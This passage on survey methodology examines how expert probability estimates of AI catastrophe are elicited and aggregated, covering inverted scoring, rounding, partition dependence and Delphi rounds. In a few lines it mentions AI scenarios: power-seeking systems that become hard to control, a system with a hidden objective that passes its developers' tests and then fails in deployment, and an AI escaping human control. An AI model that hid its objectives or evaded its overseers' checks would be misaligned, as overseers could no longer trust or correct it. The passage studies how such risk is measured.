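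Under inverted scoring, an expert who warns that a catastrophe is likely also pushes it down the list. Suppose ten experts all rate a scenario's impact 5, nine rate its likelihood 1 and one rates it 5. Compared with all ten rating likelihood 1, the dissenter raises the ordinary product of the means from 5 to 7 but lowers the inverted product from 25 to 23. Inversion also makes the method easy to game. An expert who honestly rates a scenario 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact gives it an inverted product of 10, but could raise that to 25 by rating its likelihood 1.

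### Reversing the scores from an AI survey

The 2022 scores from Kilian and colleagues show how reversing the scale might work on AI questions. Their scale runs from 0 to 1, so the reversed likelihood is 1 minus the original likelihood. The products in the table are new calculations from their published averages.

| Condition | Impact | Likelihood | Ordinary product | Inverted product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
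| Fast takeoff | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Centralised diffusion | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Advanced AI in under 20 years | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Power-seeking AI | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Advanced AI in 20 to 40 years | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

The top three by inverted product are all part of Emergence, the most dangerous and least likely of the four scenarios. This result is useful for finding neglected futures. But power-seeking, in which AI systems acquire resources and become hard to control, drops from first to fourth. Respondents considered it both more harmful and more likely than centralised diffusion, so any ranking of risk should put power-seeking above centralised diffusion.

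The survey's response scale would have limited reversal anyway. The lowest likelihood band in *AI Alternative Futures*, a spreadsheet version of the survey, runs from 0% to 10%, so reversal would give the same top score to a probability of 9% and one of 0.01%. A web form headed *Instructions*, apparently a shorter version, has a lowest band of 5% to 20% and no option for probabilities below 5%.

### Reversing detection instead of likelihood

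Engineers have a better reason to reverse a scale in failure mode and effects analysis. They list the ways a product or process can fail and rate each one for severity, occurrence and detection, usually from 1 to 10. They then multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number. The detection scale runs backwards, so a 10 means that existing checks would almost certainly miss the fault. This makes sense because a fault that escapes inspection is more dangerous than an equally harmful and equally common one that is caught.

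With a detection rating added, C still outranks B if both are equally hard to detect. B overtakes C only if its detection score is more than three times C's, which could happen with some AI failures. Kilian and colleagues describe a system that learns a hidden objective, passes its developers' tests and then fails after a small change in deployment. A score based only on likelihood and impact would not account for the tests missing this failure.

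The detection rating requires another judgment that experts may have little basis for, and multiplying the three ratings can still rank a catastrophe below a milder fault. A fault with severity 10, occurrence 1 and detection 2 scores 20, while one with severity 3, occurrence 7 and detection 2 scores 42. Developers can also manipulate the detection rating, because they know their own tests best. A team that wants less scrutiny can claim that a new test will catch the fault, lower the rating from 8 to 4 and halve the score without making the system any safer.

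### Shackle's potential surprise

The economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed measuring uncertainty by how surprised a person would be if something happened. Zero means no surprise, and the top of the scale means the person considers the outcome impossible. Rarer outcomes get higher numbers, as they do with inverted scoring, but in Shackle's theory a possible loss gets more attention the larger it is and less attention the more surprising it would be. C would therefore still come before B.

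Degrees of surprise don't have to add up to a fixed total, and neither do plausibilities as Lohn defines them. For his partly hidden die, a star has a plausibility of 4/6 and a blank has a plausibility of 5/6, since only one face is known not to be blank. The two add up to more than 1.

Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, argues that this makes Shackle's measure suitable for risks that nobody has thought of yet. A risk analysis covers only the scenarios on its list, so some analysts add a category for everything else. With probabilities, they have to decide how much to set aside for that category, and they may well set aside too little. Suppose an analyst gives four scenarios 24% each and leaves 4% for the rest. If somebody then describes a fifth scenario that deserves 14%, the analyst has to take at least ten percentage points from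 the original four, even if nothing about them has changed. With degrees of surprise, the analyst can rate the fifth scenario without changing the other ratings.

Derbyshire's main example of harm from the traditional approach is the British government's response to COVID-19 in early 2020. The government modelled the virus's spread before it imposed a strict quarantine, and the models underestimated the rate of transmission. He cites an estimate that acting a week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives. The example is a good reason to distrust early data but a weaker reason to give up probabilities, because an analyst who allowed for faster transmission could have used expected deaths to argue for an earlier quarantine.

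Nobody can calculate an expected loss from degrees of surprise, as they could from probabilities. Small risks also don't accumulate. In Shackle's system, the surprise at seeing any one of several outcomes equals the surprise at the least surprising of them, so a hundred equally surprising routes to catastrophe count the same as one. With probabilities, a hundred mutually exclusive routes at 0.1% each add up to 10%. An expert can also game the scale by rating every catastrophe unsurprising, because this doesn't require rating anything else as more surprising.

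Asking experts for surprising outcomes may be more useful than asking them to rate outcomes by surprise. *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* reports that planners at Royal Dutch Shell noticed in the 1980s that Shackle's theory resembled their own work. Derbyshire and colleagues tested the wording in an experiment about further waves of coronavirus and the British housing market. They asked participants for extreme values that were still "probable", "plausible" or "surprising", depending on the group. The first two words produced similar answers, while "surprising" produced more extreme ones. A survey on AI could use the same prompt to collect tail scenarios before anyone rates them, although extreme answers aren't necessarily accurate.

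No scoring rule can bring forward a scenario that is missing from the questionnaire. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider such omissions the central limitation of current risk analysis for advanced AI. They attribute them partly to a tendency to infer future risks only from past experience, and propose that analysts systematically invent and refine catastrophic scenarios.

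### The highest rating and the minority list

The simplest way to protect a minority's warning is to rank each scenario by the highest rating any expert gives it. If nine experts rate a scenario's severity 1 and one rates it 5, the scenario gets a 5. The majority can't dilute the warning, but one careless or dishonest answer can put a scenario at the top.

The chance of at least one mistaken top rating grows with the size of the panel. Suppose each expert has a 2% chance of ticking the top box by mistake. With 34 raters, the smallest group for any risk in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, the probability of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.98^34, or about 50%. With 163, the largest group, it is about 96%. A risk could therefore rank higher just because more people felt qualified to rate it.

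The highest rating may also fail to separate the risks at all. The panel gave each of the 24 risks an average probability of catastrophe of at least 5%, even with mitigations, so for every risk at least one expert thought a catastrophe possible. All 24 risks would therefore have tied if ranked by the worst outcome any expert thought possible.

With a minority list, the organisers keep their main ranking and publish a separate list of scenarios that at least, say, 10% of raters consider severe. C stays above B in the main ranking, but B also appears on the list if enough raters consider it severe. This method requires more support for a scenario than using the highest rating does, and it can also show how many raters share the concern.

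*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an AI Impacts survey in which between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of an extinction-level outcome from advanced AI at 10% or more. A reader who saw only a median of 5% would not know that this group was so large.

The weakness of a minority list is its threshold. If the threshold is 10%, a single rater can decide whether a scenario is listed. In a group of 34 raters, four are enough to reach 10%, so a small bloc could coordinate its answers to get a favoured scenario listed. Saeri and colleagues used screening questions at the start of the survey to require at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions, but such checks help only a little, since a bloc can consist of real experts. Organisers can also game the list by choosing the threshold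 after seeing the answers, so they should publish it before the survey opens.

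## Eliciting probabilities for rare events

Experts' answers about rare events depend heavily on the response format, and an aggregation rule has only those answers to work with. The Forecasting Research Institute got a median of 2% for extinction by AI when people answered in percentages, and a median of 1 in 30 million when it later asked the same sample to answer in odds. No aggregation rule or later correction can recover what those people believed.

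### Rounding

People tend to round their probabilities to multiples of five or ten. Shendruk lists the p(doom) figures of five prominent people, all multiples of five: above 0% for Sam Altman, 10–25% for Dario Amodei, 10–30% for Elon Musk, above 80% for Dan Hendrycks and above 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. Rounding 23% to 25% does little harm, but someone who thinks the probability is 0.1% and answers in whole percentages has to choose between 0%, which erases the risk, and 1%, which is ten times their estimate. If they round to multiples of five, they have to choose between 0% and 5%.

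Some survey forms accept only whole-number percentages, so an expert who believes the probability of an event is 0.1% must enter either 0% or 1%. Suppose 100 experts all hold that belief. The mean is 0% if they all round down and 1% if they all round up. It is 0.1% only if exactly ten of them enter 1%.

Instructions can push respondents to round small probabilities in one direction. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, defined 0% as meaning that an event is certain never to occur. An expert who believes the probability is 0.1% and takes this definition literally can't enter 0%, so on a form that accepts only whole numbers, they must enter 1%. The instructions also described everything between 0% and 50% simply as more likely not to occur than to occur, which didn't help respondents distinguish 0.1% from 40%.

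Even skilled forecasters sometimes give a probability of zero. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants, between 3% and 6% of the answers to four questions about extinction were exactly zero. Superforecasters, chosen for their record of accuracy on short-range questions, gave at least two thirds of those zeros. They presumably meant that the risk was extremely low. But the log-odds of zero are minus infinity, so an analyst averaging log-odds has to drop these answers or replace them with an arbitrary small number.

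### Careless answers

A mistake about a rare event can be far too high but only slightly too low. Suppose 97 people answer 0.1% and three careless people enter 50%. The mean is:

(97 × 0.1% + 3 × 50%) / 100 = 1.597%

Three respondents raise the mean to about 1.6%, sixteen times the 0.1% that everyone else estimated. If those three had carelessly entered 0% instead, the mean would have been 0.097%, only slightly below everyone else's estimate. The median is 0.1% in both cases.

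Decimal-point errors can raise the mean much more than they lower it. Suppose 100 people all intend to answer 0.1%, but the form expects a probability between 0 and 1. If three of them enter "0.1", the form records their answers as 10%, and the mean rises to about 0.4%. If three make the opposite mistake and their answers are recorded as 0.001%, the mean falls only to about 0.097%.

A larger panel doesn't solve the problem if the share of careless answers stays the same. If 499 people answer 0.1% and one answers 50%, the mean doubles to about 0.2%, and few surveys can expect an error rate as low as one in 500. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, a survey of 300 Americans, acknowledges that some participants didn't take all the questions seriously and that some answers contradicted each other. Experts may be more careful, but they also fill in long forms in a hurry.

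### The pull toward an even split

Careful answers can also be too high, because people tend to spread probability evenly over whatever options they see. Psychologists call this partition dependence. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving every option an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know.

Fox and Clemen tested this in five studies. In the first two, they found the pull both for separate events and for quantities that vary continuously. In the third and fourth, they found that it weakens as people know more about the subject. In the fifth, top experts in decision analysis showed it as well, although eliciting probabilities is part of their field. Earlier researchers had noticed a related error with fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail. They attributed it to listed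 causes coming to mind more easily or to people finding the categories ambiguous. Fox and Clemen showed that such explanations can't fully account for the pull.

The wording of a question can suggest options even when the form doesn't list them. When people judge the probability that next Sunday will be hotter than any other day of the week, they think of two cases and lean toward 1/2, but when the question is whether the hottest day of the week will be Sunday, they think of seven days and lean toward 1/7. This example comes from studies by Fox and Rottenstreich (2003). Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated most of them in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* and again found support for the effect, though it depended more on context than they had expected. Peer Community In, which reviewed the replication, reports that it had 603 American participants and statistical power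 above 95%, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the mixed results.

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* expresses the idea as a weighted mix of what the evidence supports and an equal share for each option. With n options and a weight w on the equal share, this can be written as:

stated probability = (1 − w) × belief + w / n

The table shows what an expert would state if w were 10%, a value chosen only for illustration.

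| Options | Equal share | Belief of 0.1% | Belief of 1% | Belief of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5.09% | 5.9% | 14% |
| 5 | 20% | 2.09% | 2.9% | 11% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.09% | 1.9% | 10% |

On a form with five options, the pull hardly affects a belief of 10% but multiplies a belief of 0.1% by about 21. It also shrinks differences between experts. If one expert believes the probability is 1% and another believes it is 0.1%, their beliefs differ by a factor of ten, but their stated answers on the same form differ by a factor of only 1.4.

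In this model, a yes-or-no question about whether a catastrophe will happen inflates small probabilities more than a question with more options does. Subtracting one answer from another can remove much of the error. Suppose an expert believes there is a 2% chance of at least a million deaths and a 0.5% chance of at least 100 million. With w at 10%, the expert would answer 6.8% and 5.45% to two yes-or-no questions. The difference, 1.35%, is close to the 1.5% that the expert assigns to the range in between. But the estimate for the most extreme outcome keeps the whole error, because there is no answer for a higher threshold to subtract from it.

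Asking experts for a lower and an upper probability doesn't solve this either. In the two studies of *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people without special training showed the same bias in both bounds, although they could have given a wide range to express their ignorance.

### What this means for the Delphi figures

In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, an even split of the 100 points would give catastrophe 20%, close to the 21.5% that the experts gave it for dangerous capabilities. A sceptic could conclude that the experts did not know and divided their points equally.

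The other results don't fit an even split across the five severity levels, which would give a mean severity of 3. The mean for dangerous capabilities was 3.49. Excluding catastrophe, an even split would average 2.5, but the experts' answers averaged 3.08, so they gave the mildest outcomes much less than an equal share. They also distinguished between risks, putting the probability of catastrophe at 12.8% for false information and less than 10% for each of six other risks.

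A pull toward 20% also can't raise a figure above 20%. If the experts' average belief about dangerous capabilities had been 10%, the pull could have raised it to 19% but not to 21.5%. However, the study's margin of error allows for a true average somewhat below 20%.

Partition dependence is a bigger problem for the study's lowest figures. If w was 20% for this panel, a reported 21.5% would correspond to a belief of about 22%, and a reported 12% to a belief of 10%, but a reported 5% would correspond to a belief of only 1.25%. If w was 25%, a reported 5% would correspond to a belief of zero. The finding that all 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations is therefore less secure than the 21.5% figure. Nobody has measured w for these experts. They rated only risks they said they knew about, which should have reduced w, but knowing how AI systems fail today may not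 help much in judging an unprecedented disaster.

High figures could also result from how broad the top severity level is. MIT FutureTech explains that experts had to use the highest level that applied to any of ten areas of harm. An expert who saw an independent 2% chance of catastrophe in each area would be right to give the top level a probability of 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%.

Saeri and colleagues say their figures summarize "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies" and warn that small changes to the definitions of the levels could move a risk across the 10% line. They add that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts. They also found their results broadly consistent with forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude, but this is limited reassurance because 2.15% is within an order of magnitude of 21.5%.

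The team considered adding a sixth level to close the gap between severe and catastrophic financial losses, but judged that it would burden the experts for little gain in precision. It would also have cut the equal share for catastrophe from 20% to 17%. Adding a level for extinction at the top would instead have raised the combined equal share of the two worst levels to 33%. A designer who wants a figure for extinction could avoid this by keeping the five levels and asking separately how likely a catastrophe, if it happened, would be to kill everyone.

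### Formats for small probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute found that people gave much lower probabilities of extinction when they answered in odds than when they answered in percentages. In its survey of 912 college graduates, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and the median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities written as odds, including 1 in 2 for a coin toss, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning over a lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming president of the United States. They then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk. The medians were 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The median for AI was 600,000 times lower than in the first survey.

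The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show which mattered more. People who see percentages may think of numbers between 1 and 99, while people who have just read about a newborn's chance of becoming president may pick a number a little beyond 1 in 10 million. A clearer test would add one group that sees the same examples as percentages and another that sees odds with everyday examples, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a given number on a die.

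The effect may be smaller for experts, many of whom had settled views before being surveyed, but it could still be large enough to matter. Experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI. If asking for odds lowered their answers by a factor of only 100, the median would be 0.03%. Until somebody runs the comparison on experts, researchers who use only one format should not treat their tail estimates as accurate even to within a factor of ten.

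The Institute put better methods for low probabilities on its research agenda in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about plans to follow up the tournament. According to the post, people treat a tiny probability as zero in most situations, but greatly overestimate it when a researcher has them think about it. A questionnaire on AI catastrophe is likely to produce overestimates, because it makes experts think about one disaster after another.

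Older methods from medicine have their own difficulties with rare events. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an attempt to get probabilities from specialists in cancer of the oesophagus, who first marked their answers on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. The specialists were uncomfortable with how little guidance the line gave, and seemed to space their marks to look neat. On a ten-centimetre line, 0.1% is a tenth of a millimetre from the end.

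The specialists then tried to imagine 100 patients with a given set of characteristics, which was hard because the cancer is uncommon in the Netherlands. Imagining 100 possible futures for AI would surely be harder, and the smallest risk anyone could express by counting them is 1%. In a third method, the specialists compared each event with a lottery, but they often struggled to picture the lotteries because these involved rare or unethical situations. A lottery with human extinction as an outcome would involve a situation that is both rare and unethical.

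Krisper's logarithmic likelihood boxes have a continuous counterpart in *The Improbability Scale*, which proposes using the negative base-10 logarithm of the probability:

IS = −log10(p)

On the proposed logarithmic scale, a probability of 1% scores 2, 0.1% scores 3, and 1 in 30 million scores about 7.5. The proposal also gives scores for familiar events, such as 2.6 for tomorrow being one's birthday and 5.8 for a royal flush in the next five cards dealt. An expert could then judge whether a catastrophe is more or less likely than each event instead of having to estimate its probability without a reference point. The proposal includes no experiment showing that people answer better with the scale.

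A logarithmic scale may also bias answers toward its midpoint. If a slider runs from 1 in a million to certainty, its midpoint is 1 in 1,000. If it starts at 1 in 10 billion, the midpoint is 1 in 100,000. Someone with no idea who leaves the slider in the middle would give an answer 100 times lower on the second scale, and both answers would look like confident, low estimates.

The probabilities given for reference events also need checking. On the Improbability Scale, the chance of being struck by lightning within a year is 5.4, or about 1 in 250,000, while the Institute's list gave the lifetime chance of dying from lightning as 1 in 300,000. Over an 80-year life, both figures can be right only if about one strike in a hundred is fatal, but the usual estimate is nearer one in ten.

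Breaking an event into steps gives experts probabilities that are easier to judge. According to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making*, the best forecasters in an earlier tournament divided difficult questions into smaller parts and looked up how often similar events had happened. Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance that an AI system tries to escape human control, a 10% chance that it succeeds if it tries, and a 10% chance that the result is catastrophic if it succeeds. The product is 0.1%, although the expert never had to judge a probability below 10%. The pull toward an even split would also distort the estimate less. With w at 10%, the probability of each step would rise to 14% and the product to 0.27%, compared with 5.09% for a single yes-or-no question.

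When a survey splits a catastrophe into steps and multiplies their probabilities, experts have to estimate each step assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Otherwise the product can be far too low, since a system able to escape may also be unusually able to do harm. The product also covers only one route to catastrophe, and a survey designer can lower it just by adding steps. For example, ten steps at 50% each give about 0.1%.

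A detailed story can make an outcome seem more likely if experts judge the story as a whole. The blog post *odds guessing experiment* (2008) relays results from a presentation that gave no methodology. Forecasting experts put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. The figure for both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations was 0.47%. The second scenario includes the first, so it can't be more likely, but the invasion supplies a reason for the suspension. Experts should therefore give a probability for each step and leave the multiplication to the analyst.

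Practice may also help. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend training forecasters in simulated worlds where they can work with probabilities below 1%. They also want to reward careful distinctions between small probabilities, which is difficult for extinction because nobody would survive to score the forecast. They propose that two teams of proven forecasters predict each other's median, which gives feedback within days. For a tail scenario, this can reward a dissenter for guessing the majority's view. Karger and colleagues suggest pairing the prediction with the forecaster's own estimate of the event, and a survey meant to preserve minority views should record the two separately.

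### Checks for a survey designer

The designer should pilot at least two formats on people like the eventual panel. Saeri and colleagues had six experts think aloud as they filled in the draft, which is a good way to find confusing definitions but can't show how much a format shifts the answers. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) is a better model for measuring that effect. Its 1,147 participants answered two sets of forecasting questions twice, several surveys apart, using the other format the second time, so each person's answers can be compared across formats.

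If the formats disagree, the designer should publish both results. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an earlier survey of AI researchers, asked about timing in two ways. Some respondents gave the probability of an event by a certain year, and others gave the year by which it would reach a certain probability. The two are logically equivalent, but the framing affected the answers to every prediction question, and the paper averaged the results. Averaging is a reasonable compromise for dates. But the average of the Institute's two figures for extinction from AI, 2% and 1 in 30 million, is 1%, and the second figure has almost no effect on it. Averaging their log-odds gives about 1 in 38,000, which neither format produced.

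Counting round answers shows how precise the data are. If nearly everyone entered 0%, 1%, 5% or 10%, the survey can't support a claim about the difference between 0.1% and 0.5%. Many answers at exactly 50%, with few at 45% or 55%, suggest that some people meant "no idea". One expert in the Delphi study explained a rating for discrimination as 70% substantial harm and 30% severe, which left 0% for catastrophe. That 0% could mean that the expert thought catastrophe was impossible or just less than 5% likely. The study's data are public, so anyone can count how many of the panel's answers were multiples of ten.

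Questions with known small answers can help show which respondents are able to use small probabilities. The probability of ten heads in ten tosses of a fair coin is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%, and the probability of twenty in twenty is about one in a million. Someone who answers 5% for ten heads may well overstate a small risk from AI too. These questions should come after the main ones, because they could otherwise lower the answers, as the Institute's examples may have done. *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a reply to the Institute's plans, suggests excluding people who do badly with small probabilities or giving them less weight. The designer should set the rule for this in advance and publish the results with and without it, since a rule chosen afterwards could exclude inconvenient opinions.

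An attention check, such as an instruction to enter 37 in a box, catches people who aren't reading, but not a careful reader who confuses 0.1 with 0.1%. A consistency check can catch some of these errors. For example, extinction can't be more probable than the death of a million people, so the survey form can flag answers that imply it is and let the respondent correct them. The form can also display each percentage as odds while the respondent types, so that 0.1% appears as 1 in 1,000.

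Finally, the designer should recontact people who gave extreme values and ask neutrally whether the number is what they meant. The same question should go to people who entered zero and to a few who gave ordinary answers, because dissenters may back down if only they have to justify themselves. In the panel with three answers of 50%, the mean falls from 1.6% to 0.1% if all three were mistakes. If only one of the three stands by the number, the mean is 0.6%, and the published results should include that person's reasons.

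## Running Delphi rounds without losing dissenting estimates

In a Delphi study, experts who see that they are outnumbered may move their estimates toward the majority's even when nobody has learned anything new about the risk.

Dalkey and other researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes its three features. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, so a dominant colleague can't sway them. Between rounds, the organisers send everyone a summary of the answers. After the last round, they use an aggregation rule to calculate the group's answer instead of asking the panel to agree. Dalkey accepted that opinions might still differ widely at that point.

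Suppose the ten-expert panel, with nine answers of 0.1% and one of 50%, goes through three rounds, and everyone moves halfway to the median each time. Nine experts are already at the median, so only the dissenter moves. The table shows the dissenter's estimates when halfway is measured in percentage points and when it is measured in log-odds.

| Round | Median | Dissenter (percentage points) | Mean | Dissenter (log-odds) | Mean |
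|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50% | 5.09% | 50% | 5.09% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 25.05% | 2.60% | 3.07% | 0.40% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 12.58% | 1.35% | 0.56% | 0.15% |

If panelists revise in percentage points, the mean falls by nearly three quarters in two revisions, and if they revise in log-odds, it falls by 97%. Log-odds may be closer to how people revise, because Dalkey found that first answers to factual questions formed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as if people had been thinking in ratios. The median stays the same in both cases, so a report that gave only the median would not show that anyone had revised.

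### Where a dissenting estimate disappears

The majority may never find out that anyone disagrees. Dalkey's participants received the median and the two quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. In the ten-expert panel, all three numbers are 0.1%. The dissenter learns that most of the panel thinks the risk is tiny, but the other nine never see the 50% estimate and have no reason to reconsider.

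Feedback that reports only the median can also hide a dissenter's success. If the dissenter persuades three colleagues to raise their answers from 0.1% to 10%, the mean rises to 8.06% and the median stays at 0.1%. In the next round, those three will see only that the median hasn't changed, and may well go back to their old answers.

Dalkey says that organisers of applied studies usually ask only the experts whose answers fall in the top and bottom quarters to write down their reasons. This produces useful arguments, but an expert can avoid the extra work by moving into the middle half. Dalkey noticed that more people moved exactly to the nearest quartile than a general drift toward the median would explain. He didn't test their motives, but people doing just enough to rejoin the group would be expected to move this way.

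Dissenters may also leave. Belton, Wright and colleagues, in *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, cite earlier research for the claim that when many participants drop out, those with dissenting views are more likely to do so. Suppose that on a panel of 100, 90 experts estimate a probability of 0.1% and ten estimate 50%, so the mean is 5.09%. If 16 of the majority and five of the dissenters leave, the mean of the remaining 79 falls to 3.26%, even though nobody has revised an estimate. A dropout rate of 21% wouldn't look alarming in a report.

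The rule for ending the study also matters. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, recommends stopping when the answers vary little enough, usually after two or three rounds. It also warns that extreme values can distort the final forecast. This advice is sensible for a sales forecast, where an extreme value is often a mistake, but when the question is about a rare catastrophe, the extreme value may be the most important answer.

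The effect of such a rule on the ten-expert panel depends on how the organisers measure the spread. If they use the distance between the quartiles, which is zero in the first round, they would stop immediately and could announce a consensus with one expert still at 50%. The standard deviation is 15 percentage points in the first round, 7.5 in the second and 3.7 in the third. If they wait for it to fall below five points, they would stop after the third round, when the dissenter has come down to about 13%.

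### What makes people revise

*Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts* (Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues, 2011) examines whether the rounds improve forecasts or merely produce consensus. Dalkey's team had tried to find out in 1968 by giving groups of 11 to 30 students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, questions with known answers, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. The students answered, saw the median and quartiles of their group's answers, and answered again.

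The group's median became more accurate on 89 questions and less accurate on 51, and it stayed the same on 80, so 64% of the changes were improvements. In all eleven groups, the median improved at least as often as it worsened, which makes luck an unlikely explanation.

Dalkey also explained the improvement. Students who kept their first answers were usually closer to both the truth and the median than those who changed. When the others moved toward the median, the group's average moved toward the better-informed students. The further a student's first answer was from the median, the more the student changed it. Distance from the truth had a much weaker effect.

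This works well when the people near the median know most. A correct dissenter on a tail scenario is far from the median, where the pressure to move is greatest. Even on his almanac questions, Dalkey found that when a group's first median was very accurate, its second tended to be worse. He also found that, for the same spread, groups made larger errors in the second round than in the first. He concluded that the answers had converged too much. Close agreement is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy after feedback than before it.

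Anonymity doesn't remove the influence of the majority. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes a multiple-choice experiment in which participants saw only a summary of the group's answers and had an incentive to admit ignorance. They still influenced each other substantially, even on questions of pure logic, and the group's accuracy depended strongly on how tricky the question was. A question about an unprecedented catastrophe could easily be tricky in this sense, meaning that many people answer it confidently and wrongly.

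When experts move toward the group mean, their average error can fall even though the mean is no more accurate. Suppose two people guess 100 and 300, and the right answer is 250. Their errors are 150 and 50, an average of 100. If both move halfway to their shared mean of 200, they now say 150 and 250, and their average error drops to 50, but the mean is still wrong by 50. A researcher who scores the individuals will report a large improvement even though the group estimate hasn't changed. An organiser who plans to publish only the pooled number should look for experiments that scored the group, as Dalkey's main test did.

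The later evidence still favours Delphi on the whole. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed experiments that compared it with pooling answers from people who got no feedback. Delphi was more accurate in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They warn that typical laboratory versions differ from the original concept, for instance in the panellists' expertise and the feedback they get, and they think a Delphi run to ideal specifications might do better. But the experiments mostly used quantities that researchers could check, and they don't show what happens to one panellist's well-founded estimate of 50% when nine colleagues say 0.1%.

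### When convergence is an improvement

Talking to others can correct plain errors. In *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014), participants estimated quantities such as the number of deaths from heart attacks, and some of them then discussed the questions online. Everyone then gave second estimates independently. The discussions made the estimates more accurate and increased agreement. In one of Dalkey's earlier experiments, however, questionnaire groups were more accurate than face-to-face groups on 13 of 20 questions. His face-to-face groups were trying to settle on a single answer, which may partly explain why the two studies' results differed.

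Experts in AI surveys may disagree only because they read a question differently. If the dissenter's 50% was the probability of any disaster costing $100 billion, and the other nine gave the probability of extinction, the dissenter should revise. The drop in the mean from 5.09% to 0.1% would then remove an error. But the majority can also misread a question, and the same feedback would then pull the one correct answer toward nine incorrect ones.

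One question in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues was ambiguous. An expert rating the risk that AI works less well for some groups described a formula that overestimates kidney function in certain patients, who may then miss out on transplants and die. The expert asked whether all those deaths count as harm or only the deaths beyond what the most plausible alternative would cause. If the alternative is an expensive test that the patients' insurance won't cover, the number of additional deaths might be small. Two experts who agree on the facts could therefore choose different severity levels.

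More rounds can't fix an ambiguous question. Saeri and colleagues also asked about risks to the welfare of AI systems, but none of the ten areas of harm on their scale covered harm to an AI. When they asked who was responsible, some experts thought the question was about harm to AI systems and others thought it was about harm to people. The team left these ratings out of its charts and warned readers not to take the low scores as a judgment that the risk is unimportant.

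### The rounds of the 2026 Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues avoided several of these problems. They showed experts histograms of the panel's answers instead of only the median, along with other experts' comments. They invited everyone to give reasons, not just the outliers. The survey software also filled in each expert's earlier answers, so experts could keep a dissenting estimate without any effort, though this also made it easy to leave a mistake uncorrected.

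For the severity questions, experts could read a language model's summary of the panel's comments and then the comments themselves. Such a summary could easily drop a minority view, but the published example, on AI systems pursuing their own goals, kept the disagreement. It described some experts as expecting a possible rapid catastrophe and others as finding the whole risk implausible. It drew on only 12 comments, though 125 experts had claimed expertise in that risk, so the other experts never saw most of the panel's reasoning.

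The study defined consensus as at least 90% of answers falling within one point of the median on a five-point scale, with more than 60% exactly on the median (the supplement gives this second threshold as 50%). The team applied this rule to questions about who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it. On vulnerability, it found consensus for 81% of the combinations of actor and risk with a median of 5, but only 14% of those with a median of 3. Part of this difference comes from the rule itself, because 5 is the top of the scale, so a median of 5 means that at least half the experts chose it.

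Ratings can meet the rule for consensus even when a minority strongly disagrees, though Saeri and colleagues call the rule conservative. For example, nine ratings of 1 and one rating of 5 pass both tests. Three of 34 raters, or 16 of 163, could choose the opposite end of the scale without preventing consensus.

The team was therefore right not to apply the rule to severity. It argued that asking for a single level would hide how uncertain each expert was, and that standard consensus thresholds don't suit full distributions. It reported the averaged distributions instead, which kept the disagreement about catastrophe visible.

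It is less clear how the rounds affected the tail. Of the 272 experts, 58 didn't finish all three rounds. The published results don't compare the rounds, so readers can't tell whether the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities was higher or lower at the start, or whether the people who left were more worried than those who stayed. Both questions would be among the most useful to check in the study's public data. Saeri and colleagues say that the method exposed the disagreements about catastrophe without resolving them, and suggest adversarial collaboration as a next step.

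### Two debates that ended in disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute had already tested whether debate and prizes could bring forecasters' estimates closer together in its 2022 tournament on existential risk. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then debated in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Each superforecaster team then merged with an expert team and debated again. The organisers rewarded persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy.

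After about four months, the two groups were still far apart on AI. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up these results with the Institute, gives the final medians:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |

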